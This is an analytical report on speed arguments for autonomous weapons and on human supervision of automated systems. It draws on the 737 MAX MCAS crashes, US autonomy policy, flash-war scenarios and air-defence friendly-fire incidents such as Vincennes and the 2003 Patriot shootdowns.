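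Boeing tested the assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. A real sensor fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of the accident flights therefore had several problems to diagnose at once, rather than the one the test pilots faced.

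Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The pilots countered it, and about five seconds later it acted again. They stopped MCAS by extending the flaps for almost two minutes, but then retracted them, and it activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but only partly in the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

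On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. They needed several activations to work out what was wrong. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS lowered the nose for 9 seconds. The captain began to counter it about 3 seconds after the movement ended. After a second activation, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser motor, but the stabiliser was still out of position and they had to keep pulling hard on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder showed two short electric adjustments, which suggests that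 the motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

Slow physical reactions alone do not explain why either crew failed. The Lion Air pilots responded to MCAS more than 20 times but never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser, the fault for which Boeing expected them to use the cutout switches. Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped and restarted, and the other warnings pointed to different problems.

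NTSB investigators found only the word "immediate" in the assumptions, with no number of seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the guidance allowed for a response within about four seconds. It also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the MAX, considering every alert that could accompany a fault, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It asked the FAA to require the same of other manufacturers and to inform foreign regulators. It also recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it called for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which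 problem to deal with first, and then for a requirement to install them.

The NTSB stressed when it published the recommendations that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which was the job of the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. Its argument does not depend on whether the pilots performed well. A designer who relies on people to correct a machine needs evidence about how ordinary crews respond to a fault together with all the alarms it triggers.

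Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates in fewer situations and pilots can more easily undo its action. It now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it with the control column.

### What weapons lack

Airbags, Auto GCAS and reactor shutdowns respond to a few physical measurements, and the readings that trigger them rarely occur without real danger. Some weapons have similarly narrow triggers. A small object flying at a tank at 300 metres per second is about as clear a sign of danger as a car crash, and the Trophy tank defence system responds to little else. A Patriot battery, however, has to distinguish hostile aircraft from friendly ones, which it can't do from a measurement of speed or height alone.

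The cost of a mistake determines how sure a machine needs to be. If acting prevents harm B when the threat is real and causes harm C when it is not, then acting does more good than harm on average when the probability of a real threat is above

C / (B + C)

If needless braking does a hundredth of the harm of a crash, a car should brake when the chance of a crash is above about 1 per cent. Suppose instead that an air-defence crew sees an object that is either a missile likely to kill 20 people or an airliner carrying 200. Counting only lives, they would need to be at least 91 per cent sure that it was a missile before firing. Many safety systems can also undo their actions, by releasing the brakes or reconnecting a power line. Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight but cannot reverse a hit.

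Weapons are also harder to test. Insurers can compare the crash records of large numbers of cars with and without automatic braking, and Auto GCAS uses a map of fixed terrain. TCAS relies on other aircraft to report their altitude accurately. An enemy has reason to hide, imitate a civilian aircraft or attack in a way that the designers did not test. Good results on a test range are therefore weaker evidence for a weapon than for a car's automatic brakes.

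An army can still draw on the 737 MAX case to test its own operators. If a weapon's safety depends on a supervisor stopping a wrong shot, the army should expose ordinary crews to the fault that would cause the shot, with all the alarms that would accompany it, and measure how many stop the shot in time.

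## How do governments and militaries argue from speed to autonomy?

Governments and militaries make two arguments from speed and often conflate them. The reflex argument, best known in its half-second version, is that some threats arrive too quickly for a person to respond. It supports automation only against those threats. The tempo argument is that a force must keep up with an opponent who lets machines decide, which could support automation almost anywhere.

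### Where each argument stops

The reflex argument compares the time a person needs to respond with the time available. It applies to a grenade that arrives in a third of a second, but not to a single drone that takes 100 seconds. Once a machine can respond in time, making it faster does not help further against that threat. An enemy can shorten the time available by firing from closer or building a faster missile, but engineers can still calculate it and show when a person would be too slow.

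Under the tempo argument, a force must act faster than its opponent, so the speed it needs rises whenever the opponent speeds up. Suppose two armies each take 60 seconds to approve a strike. One cuts this to 30 seconds by letting software choose the targets. The other stops requiring a second officer's check and gets down to 15 seconds. If they carry on, their approval times soon fall below the seven seconds or so that a person may need to understand a situation, and later below the half second that a person needs to react. Even then, the argument gives them no reason to stop, because an army whose machines decide in 0.01 seconds is still slower than one whose machines decide in 0.001 seconds.

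Faster decisions help little when something else causes most of the delay. If a cruise missile takes 20 minutes to reach its target, removing a 30-second approval makes the whole attack only about 2 per cent shorter. But in a dogfight, where pilots react to each other continuously, saving one second could decide the outcome. A planner can use such facts about the mission to choose where to stop automating, but the tempo argument does not include them.

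Two sides that both follow the tempo argument can end up worse off. Suppose that a force gains an advantage worth s when it is faster than its opponent and loses s when it is slower, and that automating costs it c on average in accidents. The results for one side are:

| | Opponent keeps people in the decision | Opponent automates |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps people in the decision | 0 | −s |
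| This side automates | s − c | −c |

If s is larger than c, automating is the better choice whatever the opponent does. The opponent faces the same table, so both sides automate, neither is faster, and each suffers the harm c. If c is larger, automating is a mistake in either case. Much of the disagreement about the tempo argument is therefore about the sizes of s and c. The table also uses a fixed value for c, although accidents could do far more harm when both sides have automated and one machine's error can set off the other side's machines.

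### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force.

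The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the 2012 version, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

American officials deliberately left the "appropriate" level of human judgment vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article from July 2026, cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that the right level changes with the setting. The article lists the time available as one factor, along with the weapon's function, its surroundings and the ways it might fail. If less time makes less human judgment appropriate, a military that builds a faster weapon may also lower the standard the weapon has to meet.

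Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review. The exemption closest to the reflex argument covers weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon.
- It attacks materiel, such as missiles or vehicles, and not people.
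- It provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It protects a base with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

The Department of Defense does not specify a number of seconds that defines a time-critical attack or a number of missiles that defines a saturation attack. Weapons exempt from the senior review must still pass realistic tests and allow appropriate human judgment.

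Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, whether or not the attack is time-critical, so it goes beyond the argument from human reaction time. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not govern how fast a military may automate its response to hackers.

### The pending revision

The 2023 text still appears to be in force. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before the memorandum.

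In the memorandum, Trump made the tempo argument. He wrote that competitors had kept developing AI and autonomous technology and were using it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He wanted the United States to keep a technical lead over them, and made no claim about human reaction time.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned in a letter whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, in the hope that a host country would then close its bases or airspace to US forces.

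Congress may write the "appropriate levels" standard into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would do so, and would also require that operators have some way to intervene in an attack or end it (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress has already enacted a provision on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, according to an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

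### From missiles to drones

The reflex argument extends most easily to drone defence, because the machine is still shooting down an incoming attacker. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, a missile-defence commander, wants systems that can choose a weapon against a drone without a person. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he told a symposium in August 2025. Defense One offered the Navy's Phalanx gun as a precedent. The Marine Corps has begun training with MADIS, a smaller system for ships and vehicles that tracks threats much faster than a person can and attacks them with jamming, Stinger missiles or a 30 mm gun. In March 2025 the weapons company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make MADIS more autonomous.

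The Phalanx gun is a weaker precedent for other autonomous weapons than it seems. It defends ships against fast missiles, which are easy to recognise over open sea, but a slow drone over land may look much like a friendly one.

Gainey's second reason was that opponents are making their drones autonomous to get past American defences. He said US capabilities are "evolving to be able to defeat autonomy". This is the tempo argument, and it would still apply even if American crews had enough time to judge every drone, because the opponent could always improve its drones again.

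Some official talk of speed concerns how quickly equipment is approved. In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to approve counter-drone equipment faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than 10 days, and that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo does not change the rules on operational use. Two days after signing it, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

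The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command has more to do with quantity and cost than with reaction time. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's mission is to build affordable uncrewed forces rapidly and win "the cost exchange", and that it should start operating by 1 October 2027. An army can buy ten thousand cheap drones quickly and still require a person to approve each attack, although approval becomes harder because more drones need more operators.

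### From defence to attack

The reflex argument rarely applies to an attack, because the attacker usually chooses when to begin. A mobile missile launcher may drive away before anyone approves a strike on it, but driving away takes minutes, which is enough time for a prepared crew to decide. Plans for offensive autonomy therefore depend mostly on the tempo argument.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change publicly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting, in which the Pentagon wrote that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It described a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it while a person monitors.

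The sentence combines both arguments but supports neither well. The "speed of future warfare" could mean that physics leaves no time for a person to respond, but the quoted passage does not identify a threat or how much time there would be to respond. The adversaries' progress is a reason to fear being slower, but it does not show that human approval causes the delay.

The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be accurate about the present, since NDTV was reporting a vision of the future. But Directive 3000.09 does not require this practice, so the Pentagon could change it without changing the directive's human-judgment standard. Just Security takes the directive to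 mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said so.

The Army is meanwhile preparing for more autonomy in attack. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army's acting secretary ordered the service in October 2026 to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" (artillery and similar weapons) and autonomous combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year. The order does not settle how much autonomy these weapons will have. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023, however, that an operator still decided whether to attack.

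Jamming provides a better reason for offensive autonomy than speed does. A drone that loses its radio link cannot receive human approval, even when there is plenty of time. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this the strongest operational case for removing people from the immediate decision, but adds that mistakes are also most dangerous in this situation because nobody can recall the weapon. The drone could instead abandon the attack when it loses contact. A commander who rejects that option risks a wrong attack to save the mission, and that choice does not depend on human reaction time.

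In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, the AI company Anthropic also raised two objections that a faster machine would not resolve. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

### Cyber defence

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, supports the tempo argument in cyber defence with figures from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that cybersecurity researchers maintain. The tracker records the average time between the public disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The researchers projected that it would fall below an hour later in 2026 and below a minute by 2028.

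Suppose a person takes an hour to review a proposed repair. That is a short delay if attacks begin a day after disclosure, but it uses up all the available time if they begin within an hour. With only a minute, a person could press a button but not review the repair. Time pressure is therefore a reason to automate some repairs well before attacks become faster than human reflexes.

The figures of an hour and a minute are projections, and an average across many flaws does not show how soon attackers will target a particular network. Defenders can also disconnect a vulnerable machine while a person checks the repair.

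Automatic repairs are also easier to accept than automatic weapons. A faulty repair can shut down an important service, but it affects the defender's own computers, and engineers can usually reverse it. Striking back at an attacker's computers is riskier because hackers often work through other people's machines.

The Cipher Brief article then turns, more cautiously, to lethal weapons and argues that human review "can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". It claims that reviewers add little unless they repeat all the machine's work, which loses the time the machine saved. But a reviewer can usefully check whether a proposed target is a hospital without redoing the analysis that produced it. The article also accepts that reviewers catch errors, including obvious ones that AI is bad at recognising.

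### Flash crashes and flash wars

If both sides let their weapons respond at machine speed, the weapons may start or widen a war before anyone can intervene. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, calls this a "flash war". In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he compared it to the sudden stock market crashes that trading software has caused.

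The best-known flash crash took place on 6 May 2010. US regulators later reported that an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the firm's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the fast trading programs exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

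The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Analysts still disagree about how much the firm's program contributed. Each program followed its own rules, and the danger came from how those rules interacted, so testing any one program alone might not have revealed it.

A circuit breaker helped to end the fall. The futures exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far, and afterwards the price steadied and began to rise. Individual shares had no equivalent protection, and some briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators soon introduced pauses for individual shares.

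Scharre argues that battlefields have no such fail-safe. An exchange can impose a pause because every trade passes through it and every trader has accepted its rules. Two armies share no such system, and if one pauses, the other may use the pause to attack. No one can cancel a missile strike afterwards, either. The comparison supports automatic limits as well as human supervision, because a machine stopped the fall in futures prices.

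An army can still build limits into its own weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Such limits could contain one side's mistake, but they would not stop the other side from shooting back.

A simple model shows what speed adds to the danger. Suppose that each side answers every attack with k times as much force, and takes T seconds to do so. After t seconds, the force has changed by a factor of

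k^(t/T)

If each answer takes half a second, 14 answers follow the first attack in the seven seconds that an officer might need to understand what is happening. If each answer is 1.2 times as strong as the attack before it (k = 1.2), the last is about 13 times as strong as the first attack. With k = 0.8, it is only about 4 per cent as strong. The conflict grows only if k is above 1, and speed then determines how far it grows before anyone can stop it. If each answer took ten minutes, the officer could intervene before the first one.

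*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, examines how autonomous weapons could weaken crisis stability, which is high when neither side in a crisis feels pressure to attack first. They imagine two swarms of autonomous weapons operating close to each other. Each side could lose its swarm to a surprise attack, so each has a reason to let its weapons fire back at the first sign of one. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, and the swarms would be fighting before anyone had checked.

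In this scenario, the tempo argument creates the conditions for the reflex argument. The commanders have no time to judge a warning because their governments have placed fast weapons within seconds of each other. Keeping the swarms further apart could restore that time.

Some strategists think that automation could also prevent a war. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. He imagined that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships would automatically fire at any Soviet ship crossing the blockade. Soviet leaders who believed this might turn back, knowing that no human would hesitate to fire. But they might think it was a bluff, since they could not inspect the software. A fault could also start the war that the ships were meant to deter. Ships take hours to reach a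 blockade, so human reaction time would be irrelevant, and the automation would serve to make the threat believable.

### Would the slower side lose?

Supporters of autonomy reply that if the United States alone holds back, it does not prevent a flash war and may lose an ordinary one, because its opponents can still act without waiting for human approval. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that some senior military and defence leaders hold this view and say that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

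There is little public evidence that competitors have removed people from such decisions. The Cipher Brief article argues only about what would follow if adversaries were willing to do so. Scharre reported that Chinese military academics had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, which shows interest but not a policy. The most concrete example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone from 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Just Security attributes the claim that it is autonomous to Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The drone also works under radio jamming, so Russia may have wanted autonomy for that reason rather than for faster decisions.

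The evidence that faster machines win is strongest for duels. In 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program knew exactly where its opponent was, which a real aircraft's sensors could not guarantee. The Lowy Institute adds that such programs can fly manoeuvres that a pilot's body could not withstand, an advantage unrelated to decision speed.

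The 2026 war in Iran provides combat evidence about a different use of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that AI helped US forces find and strike targets faster than people alone could have sustained. It also cites targeting errors in the same operations, and says it is unclear whether analysts had the capacity to check the software's recommendations. People still decided whether to strike, so the war shows that a force can become much faster without removing them from that decision. It may also show that their checks weaken as the pace increases.

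The evidence for a flash war is no better. The 2010 crash shows that fast programs can interact badly, but it happened in a market, where no program was trying to destroy another. Altmann and Sauer reason from a hypothetical crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. But that was one game with invented forces, and its players did not face the consequences of a real war. There is no publicly known case of two autonomous weapons starting or widening a war by reacting to each other.

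A force can keep its fast defence and reduce the risk of escalation by letting machines shoot down incoming missiles but requiring a person to approve any strike in return. Shooting down a missile usually kills nobody on the other side and gives the enemy little new reason to respond, whereas a strike on the launcher may kill its crew and provoke another attack. Interception also leaves the least time for a decision. Waiting for approval to strike back would, however, give the launcher more time to move or fire again. Two swarms built to attack each other could not separate the tasks so easily, because destroying the opposing weapons is both defence and attack.

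## What has happened when people supervised weapons that act in seconds?

In the best-known failures of supervised air defence, the crews had far longer than half a second to decide. Most fired at friendly or civilian aircraft they had mistaken for attackers. One crew held fire during a real attack.

| Case | What happened | Time the crew had | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | An Iraqi jet hit a US frigate, which never fired | An hour watching the jet, then about two minutes after it fired | 37 |
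| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A US cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner | About seven minutes | 290 |
| Patriot, March 2003 | A US battery shot down a British Tornado | About one minute | 2 |
| Patriot, April 2003 | A US unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 | Unclear | 1 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An Iranian unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner | Less than a minute | 176 |

### USS Stark: the crew that did not fire

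On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and its jets often flew over the Gulf to attack tankers. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that the crew had watched the aircraft for an hour and that the captain had decided not to engage it.

The missiles took about two minutes to arrive, but the crew did not realise that the jet had fired until a lookout saw a missile seconds before it hit. The ship's Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode and never fired. Navy investigators blamed the captain and the officer running the combat centre for failing to prepare the ship's defences.

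The Stark's crew had already watched the jet for an hour and considered it harmless, so more time would probably not have helped them. A warning that the jet had fired would have helped. Setting the Phalanx gun to automatic mode might also have helped, because it could then have shot at the missiles without waiting for anyone to notice them. The Stark is therefore the best evidence for automation among the five cases, though the missiles came from ahead, where the ship's superstructure may have blocked the gun.

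### USS Vincennes: a climbing airliner

After the attack on the USS Stark, the US Navy gave captains in the Gulf much more freedom to fire first. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off nearby.

- At 10:47 Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on the ship's radar. It had left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.
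- Over the next few minutes, the crew identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent warnings on military and civilian radio channels and got no answer.
- At about 10:51 Captain Will Rogers told his headquarters that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away unless it turned back.
- Just after 10:54, when it was about 10 nautical miles away, he fired two missiles.

Bode and Watts date the decision to 10:51, four minutes after detection. They quote the Pentagon's investigation, which found that Rogers had "an extremely short decision window". But he did not have to rely on reflexes, and he let the aircraft come closer than he had said he would.

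Rogers's main problem was wrong information. Officers told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but Aegis recorded it climbing. The officers were possibly mistaken because Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have seen an aircraft descending. One operator had also reported a military transponder code, which probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas.

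The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had probably led the crew to misread its data. They also recommended changing the large displays to show altitude. Bode and Watts object to blaming human error alone, because the crew had to piece together information about the aircraft from confusing displays during a gun battle.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data and decided not to fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His specialists identified its civilian transponder code almost as Vincennes fired. Another minute might have saved the airliner if the two ships had compared what they knew. The comparison between the ships is imperfect, because the aircraft was heading for Vincennes, which, unlike Sides, was also fighting gunboats.

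An automatic alarm pointing out that the aircraft was climbing could have helped. Letting Aegis decide when to fire would have been riskier, because the crew had already labelled the airliner an F-14, and Aegis could have acted on that label.

The crews of Stark and Vincennes made opposite mistakes, and making it easier to fire prevents mistakes like Stark's but causes more like Vincennes's. Suppose a crew scores every approaching aircraft for how hostile it looks. Harmless aircraft average 0 and attackers average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1.

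| | Attackers missed | Harmless aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at scores above 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Fire at scores above 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| Better information (attackers average 3), fire above 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

The looser rule catches more attackers but nearly doubles mistaken shots. Better information catches just as many attackers and reduces mistaken shots.

### The Tornado: a minute to decide

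At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry and gives the most complete public account.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was heading straight for them. The system sent a signal to check whether the object was friendly and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile in self-defence. The object was a Tornado aircraft, and both men aboard died.

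The British inquiry found several failures behind the wrong symbol and the missing reply:

- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado matched it when it began to descend.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used.
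- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

Waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown. The Ministry of Defence states that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited for part of that minute, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry criticised that training and the rules for firing, though it found that the crew had followed the rules. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

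The inquiry's findings are even stronger evidence for the value of better information. It concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted identification system would have prevented the shootdown. It also called for a narrower definition of the threat, which could be made by changing settings. More automation would not have helped, because the machine had misclassified the aircraft.

### The F/A-18: an order that fired a missile

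Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting Patriot launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was meant to give people a second look. Hawley, the Army psychologist who later studied the incidents, describes how this safeguard failed.

On 2 April, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. To prepare to fire, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his carrier.

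In its summary, Central Command instead found that a battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that the headquarters had then labelled the jet's path as a missile track, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news story in the AI Incident Database. The story adds that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but that the summary did not explain why they had misidentified the aircraft.

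Better identification equipment might have stopped the shot if Patriot was tracking the jet. But if it was tracking a phantom, there was no aircraft on that track to identify, and the crew needed some way to recognise interference.

On Hawley's account, the clearest remedy would have been semi-automatic mode, in which readying the launchers would not have fired anything without a separate decision. More time before the order might also have helped, but only if the officer had used it to check which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. It considered the evidence available at the time sufficient to do so, but Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight.

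### What the Patriot inquiries blamed

In Hawley's view, the Army had created the conditions for both shootdowns years earlier. Hawley (2007) reviews how the Army had handled the system's human side in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and reports that tests had repeatedly shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army gave its crews less training and put less experienced people at the controls.

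Patriot crews trained by repeating set drills, which did little to prepare them to question a wrong classification. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

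Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, because the crew cannot tell when to intervene. He had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in this conclusion. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, also found that operators had learned to trust largely automatic software that was poorly suited to the war. It recommended giving operators more control.

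The Board's figures help to explain why a system with few errors still produced so much friendly fire. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If F is the number of friendly flights, p the chance that Patriot wrongly engages a given flight, and M the number of enemy missiles it engages, then

share of engagements that are friendly fire = Fp / (Fp + M)

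Two errors in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500, but two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were friendly fire. Reducing that share to 1 per cent in the same war would require an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights. In a war with 900 enemy missiles, the same two errors would have been only 0.2 per cent of engagements. Automatic settings designed for a heavy missile attack can therefore be a poor choice when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

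The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success, with eight interceptions and a probable ninth. Hawley accepts a high level of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force banned Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so his view was never tested. The ban prevented a repeat of the Tornado incident but increased the risk from real missiles.

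### Flight 752: a misaligned radar

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace to airliners.

Iran's civil aviation authority found in its final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had failed to realign the radar after the unit moved, so every direction it showed was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner therefore seemed to be coming from somewhere other than the airport. The operator tried to report it to the command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, without the required approval, and fired again about 30 seconds later.

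An Iranian general said soon after the shootdown that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Ten seconds is much longer than a person's reaction time. More time would have helped if the operator had used it to reach the command centre, but the link was broken, so he might only have waited longer for an answer. A correctly aligned radar and a list of departing flights would have addressed the misidentification more directly, and closing the airspace would have kept the airliner on the ground.

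The Iranian report is evidence that the radar error and the failed message mattered, but Iran was investigating its own armed forces. A Canadian government team, which had no access to the missile unit, found no evidence that the attack was premeditated and concluded that Iran had not adequately explained how the errors happened. Neither inquiry gives good reason to think that more automation would have saved the aircraft. A machine that fired by itself would have used the same misaligned radar and would not have needed permission.

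### Have air defences lowered the standard of human control?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automated air defence have made a weaker form of human control seem normal. They examined the 28 systems in their catalogue, which at least 60 states have used. Eleven are short-range defences, 11 protect wider areas and six are designed to stop ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts wanted to cover all three types, the main countries developing autonomous weapons, and the period from the 1970s onwards. They deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which others had considered unproblematic, and three systems involved in airliner disasters.

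Bode and Watts found that operators had gradually moved from controlling weapons to supervising them. They call a supervisor's control "meaningless" if the supervisor cannot realistically exercise it. They say that operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and what is happening around it, and be able to question its conclusions.

The study's boldest claim is that this practice has changed what governments regard as acceptable without their openly deciding to change it. The claim has some support. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, suggested in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to remain under meaningful human control. If even campaigners accept weapons that give a person a few seconds to override them, governments will probably find it easier to accept the same limit in other weapons.

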